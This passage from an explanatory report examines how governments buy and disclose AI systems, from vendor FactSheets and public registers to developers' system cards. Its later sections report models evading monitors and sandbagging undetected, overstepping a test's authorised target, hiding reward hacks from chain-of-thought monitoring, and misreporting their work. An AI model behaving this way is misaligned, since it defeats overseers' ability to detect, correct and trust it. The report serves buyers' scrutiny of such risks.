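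Even fewer vendors reported results of performance tests. Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave none, and 18 of those 21 named a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, without a number. (Elsewhere the paper counts 22 vendors with the lowest evaluation score, rather than 21.) The vendors that did report results gave too little detail for the top score, which requires stating the method, who ran the tests, and when the vendor repeats them. One supplier of an internal chatbot disclosed that its precision was 79.5%, below its own target of 90%, but it still got only a 2 because it left out the method. None of the vendors used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare two products even when both vendors reported results.

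Some vendors answered the performance question by describing business benefits instead. One reported that its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70 to 90 percent. That may well be true and useful, but a misaligned system can also do very well on this sort of measure. The model that handles benefits claims would show very large time savings, and wrongly refusing complicated claims would make them look even larger.

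Vendors also gave little detail about governance. Even when asked for any information about their responsible AI strategy, many left the field blank, supplied broken links or wrote that the work was still in progress.

These findings bear on misalignment only indirectly, because the rubric measures how much a vendor discloses rather than whether the product is misaligned. A sound product could score 1 and a misaligned one 3. The study did find that most vendors left out what the system learned from, which tests it was given and how it did on them. A buyer would need these facts before starting to look for goal misgeneralization.

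The sample also limits how far the result generalizes. All the vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure, so they may be more forthcoming than other vendors. They were selling to local governments, and the form they filled out was voluntary and much of it was public. A company bidding for a large federal contract has more to gain from a detailed answer and may be able to give it in confidence. We can't tell from the study how much difference that would make.

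### Vendors who won't say and vendors who can't know

Some vendors withhold information they have. Several told Kuehnert and colleagues that they treat anything sent to a government as public, because competitors can request it under public-records laws. One warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands." Another would leave out its methods because they gave it an advantage over competitors. These vendors wanted to protect details such as their prompts and how they had fine-tuned a model, which are also useful evidence about misalignment, as the Gopher example showed.

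The form can also serve as marketing, which gives vendors little reason to dwell on the conditions in which their system fails. The coalition makes completed FactSheets searchable, so the form may be the first thing a potential customer sees of a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some customers don't press vendors about failures either. The researchers heard from one official who didn't care about the programming, only about how the AI solved the problem.

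Other vendors build on a model that someone else developed and don't have the information themselves. Several of these vendors in the study used the form to state where their responsibility ended.

Polimorphic's *GovAI Coalition Vendor Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a system the company sells to local governments to answer residents' questions by phone, chat and search. In December 2024 the system ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Polimorphic wrote that it didn't train the language model itself. OpenAI, not Polimorphic, decided when to update the model, and there was "no option to revert to previous versions." A city that had tested the system thoroughly could therefore end up using a different model later.

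Polimorphic gave more information about what it controlled. It had tested the system on synthetic questions and real ones from towns and cities of very different sizes, and it warned that errors were more likely when the AI had to infer something that the city's documents didn't state. It reported an accuracy of 90%, but not how many questions it had asked or what the wrong answers had in common. At that rate, if 10,000 residents each asked one question, about 1,000 would get a wrong answer. The overall figure doesn't show whether these would be scattered mistakes about opening hours, which would be a nuisance, or concentrated among questions about who qualifies for help, which would deserve investigation.

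The company also had no formal study it could share. It pointed to tests by its customers and offered aggregated results on request. A careful buyer should ask for those results.

The remedy for a missing answer depends on why the vendor didn't give it. A confidentiality agreement might persuade a vendor to show its prompts or failed tests, but if the vendor never had the developer's results, someone has to get them from the developer. Other vendors could find out the answer but haven't. A company can't inspect GPT-4o's training data, but it can run its own product on difficult cases and count the failures. Relying on someone else's model therefore doesn't excuse leaving the performance field empty, and the 18 vendors that named a measure without giving a number presumably had some idea how to calculate one.

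These vendors can all look alike in their written answers, so a missing answer is less of a warning. In the earlier worked example, 100 of 1,000 systems had a serious hidden problem, and any response other than a clean test report raised the chance of a problem from 10% to 28%. Suppose that half the vendors in each group can't get the report, regardless of what it contains, and the rest behave as before.

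| Return | Problem systems | Sound systems | Chance of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean test report | 15 | 360 | 4% |
| Anything else | 85 | 540 | 13.6% |

A clean report is as reassuring as before, but only 375 systems have one, down from 750. A missing report now hardly helps a buyer tell a bad system from a sound one whose vendor is poorly informed. A buyer that rejected every system without a report would turn away 540 sound ones.

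### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works best as the start of a relationship in which the vendor gradually tells the agency more. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a "gotcha". The vendor and the agency then worked on the system together.

On this view, even vague answers have some value. When a vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, an agency could follow up by asking what the reviewers do. In TechBetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, a co-author of the study, advises agencies not to expect a small company to reveal everything at once, and to judge a FactSheet by whether it gives them enough to start a serious discussion. She advises vendors to stop treating it as a brochure. The researchers also advise the coalition not to base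 a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and they expect agencies to also need independent audits, pilots or their own tests.

This is a reasonable defence of the form, and probably the right way to use it for most products. Vendors that fear public-records requests may well say more in a meeting than on a form. But for misalignment, the approach depends heavily on what the buyer already knows. An official won't think to ask about the cases missing from a model's training without knowing that a model can score well while pursuing the wrong goal. Timing also matters, because an agency has more influence before it signs a contract than after.

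### Whether buyers can use the answers

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. Better question lists had helped some of them decide what to ask, but they often couldn't interpret the replies. A privacy specialist's department asked vendors for an R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for, but nobody there could say what value was good enough. Several employees wanted fixed thresholds, which reformers had deliberately left for each city to choose.

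Staff who don't know the risks may also never raise them. One participant's team bought a chatbot without considering hallucinations or discussing inaccuracy with the vendor. Johnson and colleagues heard several accounts of vendors leaving out basic information unless asked. If a well-known fault like hallucination can go unmentioned, a goal that appears only under new eligibility rules seems much less likely to come up.

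An official who recognises a bad answer also needs the authority to act on it. In a city that required an AI review before purchase, an IT director turned down a vendor that called basic facts about its model's performance "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities lacked that power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors fell short of the city's standards. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, so while they could still walk away, they had to rely on written answers and sales demonstrations.

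Disclosure sometimes worked. The maker of an autonomous drone system was open about its limitations, and the city rewrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. The "poor conditions" field is there to prompt this kind of exchange, which succeeded here because the vendor knew where its product failed and the city could do something about it.

After deployment, cities often had to monitor AI systems without the vendor's help. The vendor of a gunshot detector supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so staff devised their own measures. Some employees welcomed doing this kind of work themselves because it stopped vendors from reporting selectively. Others thought monitoring was the vendor's job. For misalignment, it is better for cities to do their own testing if they have the staff, because they can choose cases the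 vendor never tried.

Most AI in these cities never went through the formal procurement process. Employees bought cheap tools on purchasing cards, signed up for free ones, accepted donations or joined another government's contract. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. Questions in a formal tender don't cover these tools, or the AI that vendors add to products a city already uses. Some cities responded by setting up a separate AI review that also covers free tools.

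The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and large cities are over-represented in the study. The coalition published its FactSheet only halfway through the interviews, so the cities had little experience with it, and some cities will have improved since. Governments smaller than those in the study probably have less expertise, because participants from small cities already felt behind.

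The training material for these officials may not close the gap. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide based on the same interviews, describes nine risks, including bias, privacy, over-reliance and cybersecurity. One of them, "use misalignment", means using a general-purpose model for something it wasn't bought, designed or tested to do. That entry doesn't tell officials that a model might pursue a different goal while doing its assigned job. The guide does explain that developers can't fully predict or control how their systems behave, which is a good reason to ask what tests they ran.

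Federal agencies have more money and specialists, but they report similar trouble. For its April 2026 study, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. It also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department. Officials at all five agencies said limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made it harder to buy AI.

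One of the 13 real acquisitions resembles the invented benefits office's. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses machine learning to help assess veterans' benefit claims. Officials on that project told GAO they had struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. An office without that expertise could receive an excellent test report from one bidder and a glossy summary from another, and not know how much more credit to give the report.

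Officials at all five agencies also had difficulty deciding how to test AI, both before and after awarding a contract. NIST staff said that well-defined, universal tests don't yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex. Without such tests, it is harder to replace a vendor's description with a standard score, and an agency usually has to build its own tests from the work it wants done. Building them requires experts, whom the agencies are short of.

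The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also ran into a contract problem when it bought a generative AI tool to help local communities plan for disasters. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, and officials said the terms prevented them from requiring the vendor to test the tool after the award. In another case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. When a vendor adds AI that the buyer didn't request, no one may have written any questions about it.

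GAO also found agencies that had learned to rely more on their own tests. Officials on Maven, a military project that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones. The officials' teams included computer scientists and testing specialists. GSA runs leading models through a set of performance tests over time to judge whether new versions justify their price. Neither approach depends much on what the vendor writes, and an agency that already runs such tests could add cases designed to expose misalignment.

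The 13 cases aren't a representative sample, and GAO analysed contracts that agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, before OMB issued its current rules. So the study is better evidence of the expertise agencies had than of how well the new contract terms work.

Agencies were also failing to record what they learned. FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. As far as GAO reports, this was ordinary error, but someone looking for goal misgeneralization also needs to spot mismatches between training and use. The officials told the vendor about the problem but kept no record of it. FEMA continued with that vendor for another 12 months, although Homeland Security later reported that it had retired the tool.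 GAO recommended that the four agencies require staff to record such lessons and share them through a central repository, and all four agreed. With a record of the problem, another FEMA office using the same contract could have tested the model on images from its own region before relying on it.

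## What published government records contain

Officials in the UK, Canada and the United States have to publish forms about many of the AI systems they use, though they might not write down what they learn about a system. The forms show which systems a government runs and roughly how staff supervise them, but it is much harder to learn from them how anyone tested the systems.

### How many systems have a record

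Computer Weekly reported early criticism that few UK bodies were using the ATRS even though the government had hundreds of AI-related contracts. By May 2025 the Government Digital Service had 59 records, 53 of them added in 12 months. The total reached 125 by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* has since collected 136 records from 73 public bodies. DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions published the most, with only six each.

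By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every in-scope tool they had identified. The Government Digital Service overstates the coverage when it says this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The list of tools dates from March 2025 and leaves out arm's-length bodies, and most internal agents don't need a record. A department that started using an agent that summer could have met the target without publishing a record for it.

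Governments differ in how much they ask about each system. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) compared the UK's records with registers in Chile and the EU. The US row below uses the fields in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

| Register | Records | Fields per record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chile (run by a university), 2024 | 101 | 17 to 19 |
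| EU, 2024 | 1,666 | 46 |
| UK ATRS, 2024 | 9 | 37 to 72 |
| US federal inventory, 2025 | 3,611 | Up to 32 |

To learn how the three registers work and what value they create, Arriagada and Garrido interviewed nine people who run, contribute to or use them. Their study therefore doesn't establish whether the answers in the registers are accurate. A register with more fields also doesn't necessarily contain more information, since a department can't describe the architecture of a model like GPT-5.2 if the developer keeps it secret.

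In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well ATRS records help the public understand and trust the government's algorithmic tools. Its roadmap mentions the evaluation in two sentences and gives no method or results. Even a very good result would be weak evidence about misalignment, because a clear and reassuring record could raise trust in the benefits model while the model kept refusing complicated claims.

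Australia has a similar problem with coverage. Since February 2025 it has required government bodies to publish statements on how they use AI. Researchers led from the University of Sydney found no statement for 30 bodies that might have needed one, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The Digital Transformation Agency considers those bodies out of scope, so the missing statements may reflect a disagreement about who has to publish rather than a failure to comply. The researchers want an explicit list of the bodies bound by the policy.

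Very few of the statements the researchers did find were available through a clear, direct link. Some were detailed, while others fell short of the government's own standard. The researchers recommend rewriting that standard so that agencies can't comply "formally" without giving meaningful information.

### A Canadian form for employment insurance

One published AIA, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a system much like the one in the invented benefits office. It may not be typical of Canadian forms, but it is a useful example of what a reader could learn about goal misgeneralization. It describes a model that sorts recalculations of employment insurance benefits, which officers carry out when new information arrives or someone's circumstances change. About 300,000 of these tasks come in each year, and during the pandemic the number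 passed 1.7 million. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and give officers more time for the rest.

The department built the model itself, so it can't blame a vendor for missing information. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it uses the insurance program's own data. It can't plan or deceive, but it could learn a shortcut that works on its training claims and fails on new ones, a simpler problem related to goal misgeneralization.

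One question on the form is how the department will ensure that the system is "confined to addressing the client needs identified above". This question comes closest to misalignment because it is about keeping the system to its purpose. The department cites a "rigorous approval process" under the Directive and random manual spot checks of claims the model predicts will not change. Officers will also recalculate any claim a claimant asks about, and a separate integrity branch reviews certain contentious issues.

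The approval process is almost no evidence about goal misgeneralization, because any department under the Directive could cite it, whatever its model had learned. The system is also rated Level I, the lowest, and for that level the form lists "None" under both peer review and approval to operate. Even a strict approval before launch wouldn't cover kinds of claims that first appeared after launch.

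The spot checks are much more useful. They cover the claims where a harmful mistake would be hidden, and because the sample is random, the model doesn't determine which of its decisions staff see. In the benefits office, checks like these would include some of the complicated claims that the model had confidently closed. But the department gives no sample size and no error rate at which it would stop using the model.

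Suppose 1% of the claims the model closes are of a new kind, and the model gets all of them wrong. A random check of 100 closed claims has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a check of 300 has a 95% chance. But if the model also gets 10% of the ordinary claims it closes wrong, staff who check 100 will find about 11 errors, only one of them from the new kind. They would have to group the errors by type of claim to notice the pattern, and the form doesn't indicate whether they do.

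The only performance result on the form is a 90% success rate at identifying claims whose benefits wouldn't change. This could mean that 90% of the claims the model labels "no change" really need none, in which case closing 100,000 of them would wrongly close 10,000. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of all the claims that need no change, in which case the rate doesn't measure how many others it closes by mistake. The department also doesn't say which years' claims it used for the test. That matters because the surge during the pandemic came from temporary simplification measures, and a model that learned from those claims might do worse on ordinary ones, and vice versa.

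The department names a worst case, in which someone entitled to a higher benefit has their claim marked "no change". The answer is candid, and the spot checks target the right error. Waiting for claimants to ask about their files is a weaker safeguard, because the form requires no notice to claimants at Level I and an underpaid person may not know there is anything to ask about.

Many of the other written answers are poor. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six of them, including three that were supposed to explain why the effects on claimants would be brief or slight. It also answered that the system connects to other IT systems, then that it works within a closed system that connects to no others.

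The department's answers to the yes-or-no questions about safeguards revealed more. Staff can override the model, and the department logs it when they do. The audit trail records every recommendation and which version of the model made it, so investigators could find all the claims that a faulty version had closed. But the department admitted that it has no way to capture feedback from the system's users, no process for granting and revoking access, and no way for the system to give reasons when required. It had little reason to hide these oversight gaps, because its project was already at the lowest level and more mitigation points couldn't have lowered it.

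### High-impact systems in the US inventory

The US inventory is much larger than the UK's collection, though its size partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025, which a spokeswoman attributed to more comprehensive reporting rather than any major change in use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

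Nine of the 32 fields cover risk management, and agencies have to complete them only for high-impact systems in full use. Seven of the nine are multiple-choice, such as "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?", and none of them collects test results. OMB asks for the vendor's name but has no field for the underlying model. The best place to look for signs of goal misgeneralization is a free-text field, which applies to more systems, about the data used for training and evaluation.

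*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's file, counts the answers for all 445 high-impact systems:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
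| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

About 71% of the answers are blank, but agencies didn't have to answer for the many systems that aren't in full use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information. A single missing answer puts a system in that group, so the figure doesn't mean that agencies left most fields empty.

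Inventory entries have long been incomplete. GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. Agencies also obtained extensions of up to a year for 206 of the riskier uses in the 2024 inventory, according to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026).

The "in progress" answers are more informative than most of the blanks, because an agency already using a system whose fail-safe is still in progress has admitted an oversight gap. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and nobody had completed an independent review. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands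 AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that the FBI listed nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, before completing the required impact assessments.

These answers vary more than the uniform "yes" of a box-ticking question, but mostly in how far each agency has got with its compliance work. An agency could report a completed test for a misaligned system if the test wasn't designed to detect misalignment, and an unfinished assessment for a sound one. The fields also don't cover how many staff review a system's output. The Agriculture Department lists four high-impact uses, and it could answer all nine questions without reporting what Rojas said about human review, which Will learned from a conference.

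### How systems lose the high-impact label

An agency answers the nine risk questions only if it decides that a system is high-impact, and some of those decisions have changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously flagged as affecting rights or safety, 85% kept the stricter treatment, but 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included a system that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Eight uses that hadn't been flagged before gained the stricter treatment.

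The 2025 inventory also has 110 entries for systems that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would cover the benefits model even if it only drafted recommendations.

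More labels changed around April 2026, when agencies had to make high-impact systems comply with the rules or stop using them. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department removed the label from Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This may have been right for an assistant that mostly drafts documents. But Copilot Studio is a tool for building agents, so one label for the whole product doesn't show what any particular agent can do.

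Other agencies rarely use the high-impact label. The Department of Health and Human Services applied it to two of its 447 uses, and the Small Business Administration (SBA) applied it to none. In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A month earlier, the Office of Personnel Management had advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

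Waivers have been rare so far, and most agencies don't mention any. The Energy Department waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it had not classed the tool as high-impact and so presumably didn't need the waiver. Agencies may have little use for waivers if they can reclassify a system instead, because removing the high-impact label lifts all the required practices at once.

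OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively unless a use is high-impact. Many of these uses are harmless, such as scheduling meetings or planning routes, but the list also includes generating code and managing security controls for information systems. An agent with permission to change an agency's software or security settings could therefore appear as one line in a public list. The US inventory covers more internal tools than the ATRS does, but it can still contain very little information about those that could do serious damage.

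### Reading a blank answer

A blank field may mean that a risk doesn't apply, that nobody knows the answer, that the agency didn't have to give one, or that the agency has the answer and hasn't published it. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about its risk management in 2025 than in 2024. Friedler told FedScoop that the department might still have been taking the same care, but the missing detail gave "a lot less confidence" that it was. Around the April deadline, the department updated its inventory, filling in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. A reader of an earlier copy could have mistaken late publication for missing safeguards.

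Some omissions are deliberate. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 24 systems that agencies declined to describe in detail, mostly because of disclosure risks or legal restrictions. OMB allows agencies to withhold only the details they can't release, and prohibits them from withholding information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. UK officials are freer to write a vaguer answer without marking it as an exemption, so a full internal ATRS record could contain test results or known failures that the public version leaves out.

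In the Canadian form, the department reported that it has documented processes for testing its datasets for biases and "other unexpected outcomes", and for managing the risk of outdated or unreliable data. It said neither set of information is public. Those files might show whether anyone compared pandemic claims with ordinary ones before the model started closing claims.

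## What developers' safety reports tell a buyer

If a vendor can't describe how its underlying model behaves, it may be able to forward the developer's system card, which does. Developers publish these cards with most of their leading models, and the cards now include results on deception, sabotage and cheating, topics that neither the ATRS nor the FactSheet covers. A buyer needs only the model's exact name to find the right card.

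Developers' safety reports can take a long time to read. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the alignment assessment starts on page 90, after long chapters on weapons, hacking and manipulation. An official who reads only the executive summary will see the developer's conclusions but few of the tests behind them.

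### What the cards report about misalignment

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

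Weaker monitoring could explain part of the fall in flags. OpenAI's internal monitors examine a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the flags in the simulation may have come from a similar monitor. If Sol seriously misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra did so 80 times and the monitor caught 40, flags would halve even though serious misbehaviour fell by only a fifth.

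Anthropic spreads its evidence over several documents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and refers to Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated a very low alignment risk. The Fable 5 card describes the behaviour of Mythos 5, the same underlying model, as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. An official who starts with the Opus 5 card may therefore have to read two older cards to understand the comparison.

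Anthropic also writes separate risk reports. The first, a pilot report on sabotage, took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The 60-page report describes nine ways a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic has committed to similar reports for every future model that advances the frontier, so a buyer of Claude should ask for the latest one along with the card.

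In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when given a tempting opportunity, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading.

| Model | What the developer measured | Result | What a buyer should check next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Serious flags in over 54,000 coding tasks | About half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol | How much misbehaviour the monitor misses |
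| GPT-6 Astra | Sabotage on testers' instructions | Sometimes evaded internal monitors | How often, and on which tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sabotage of safety monitoring when tempted | None | Whether the model recognised the test |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Attempts to game grading in training | Rare | The rate, and how Google detected them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Alignment compared with earlier models | No new concerning properties | The results for Fable 5 |
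| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Test awareness linked to a concrete choice | 43% of audit transcripts | Whether behaviour got better or worse |

Nobody can rank the three developers from these results. Each developer chose its own tests and mostly compares a new model with its own older ones, so an agency deciding between Claude and Gemini has no common scale to judge them by.

### Reading a claim that a model is better aligned

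Some of the most impressive results come from tests that a model could pass for the wrong reason. To find out whether Astra would cheat when a task was too hard, OpenAI took the most difficult problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and placed a second "flag" (the item a model retrieves to prove it has succeeded) in the software that ran the test. A model that couldn't reach the real flag could go outside its authorised target and take the other one. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%.

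*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that Astra behaved well because it recognised the trap. Training could also explain the behaviour, since a model that has practised on similar situations can pass without having learned to respect limits elsewhere. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the card to clarify how this test relates to Astra's training.

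The number of runs matters too. If a model never oversteps in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent that reconciles a tax authority's payments every night would overstep about 11 times a year.

A better-behaved model can be more dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic described Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. For example, if a new agent oversteps half as often as the old one but offices trust it with payments ten times as large, the expected loss is five times as high.

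Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Astra's card in *GPT-6 Astra*, accepts OpenAI's finding that the model has become harder to monitor. He considers some of OpenAI's reassuring claims unjustified, including those about whether Astra can hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. He also thinks some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign. Buyers have reason to trust a developer's unfavourable findings more than its reassuring ones, because a developer gains little commercially by inventing a bad result.

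In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and suggests checking whether a reader can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguard and the remaining risk. For Astra, the measured behaviour is that the model can evade monitors under adversarial conditions. One of the safeguards is more monitoring, which OpenAI applies to all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. A buyer therefore needs to know how well those monitors work on a model that is trying to evade them.

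### How Gemini learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts

Google's experience shows why a buyer should ask a developer how it trained a model as well as how it monitors the model. In one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

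Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures for a small run from Google's safety report. The run wasn't part of any production model. Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

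If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned hacking would have seen a dramatic improvement, even though silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

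Suppose one vendor sells the model from the start of this run and another sells the model from the end. Both can truthfully answer yes to "Do you monitor the model's reasoning?" But even a monitor that catches every hack the model mentions would miss 11% of hacks in one product and 36% in the other.

A better form would include the follow-up question "Did any reward or penalty in training depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning, even by accident, and how did you check?" A developer can have a policy against this and still do it by mistake, so citing the policy isn't enough. The best answer would compare the shortcuts visible in the model's work with those it mentioned, as Google did. Integrators should answer too, because a company that trains a model further on benefits claims, using a grader that reads everything the model writes, could cause the same problem.

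Researchers had already warned about this. OpenAI's experiments in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that an older model, GPT-4o, could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it cheating. Adding such a monitor to the training reward helped when the training pressure was light, but under heavier pressure, models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called such monitoring promising but fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

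A vendor could truthfully answer "no" to the follow-up question and still sell a model that is hard to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI argued in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models' inability to control their chains of thought was reassuring for safety. Six months later, it reported that Astra had more of this control than its predecessor. Some safety researchers also think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

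OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies several reasons a model can become harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture can let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. Buyers should therefore also ask for results on how well monitoring works for the version they are buying.

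*Why do models task game?*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent their work without writing any plan to deceive in their reasoning. A typical line before a false report was "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers can't tell how much of this is deceptive intent and how much is careless habit. If the tax authority's agent behaved this way, officials could read all its reasoning and still wrongly believe that it had opened every invoice, unless they also checked the log.

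### From the developer's model to the buyer's system

Even an excellent card describes how a model behaved in the developer's tests, and a government office may use the model with different prompts, tools and safeguards. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in some areas of child safety and reported that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely fixed them. A school using the model through another company's product might not get that prompt, so the weaknesses could remain even if the vendor forwarded the card in good faith.

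Different products can also share a model. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the two use the same model, but Fable has extra classifiers that screen its use. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the model alone, without the safeguards around its products. Those tests may be a better guide for an agency that connects the model to its own software, but the agency should ask whether OpenAI's misalignment monitoring covers the way it buys access, and who would tell it if the monitoring flagged something.

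Any further training makes the card even less reliable. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. A governance expert objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they came from. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that year without a technical safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Developers may publish least about the cheaper or specialised models that agencies often have good reasons to buy.

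Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists hallucinations, possible slowness and continuing work on jailbreak resistance in its section on known limitations, then refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more. A vendor could use this card to satisfy OMB's request for a model card, but the agency would learn very little from those limitations about whether the model pursues the wrong goal.

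But a card sometimes contains information that a buyer would struggle to discover alone. Willison highlighted a passage in the Fable 5 card about hidden limits on Claude's effectiveness when users ask for help developing frontier language models. Anthropic imposed these limits so that Claude wouldn't speed up the development of rival systems. Without the card, a government laboratory working on its own language model could mistake this deliberate restriction for an ordinary lack of ability.

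Outside testing can make a card more trustworthy if it covers the risk the buyer cares about. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that findings by the evaluation organisation METR were consistent with Anthropic's own low rating for automated AI research. The benefits office can't learn from that result whether the model handles complicated claims properly.

### How quickly a card goes out of date

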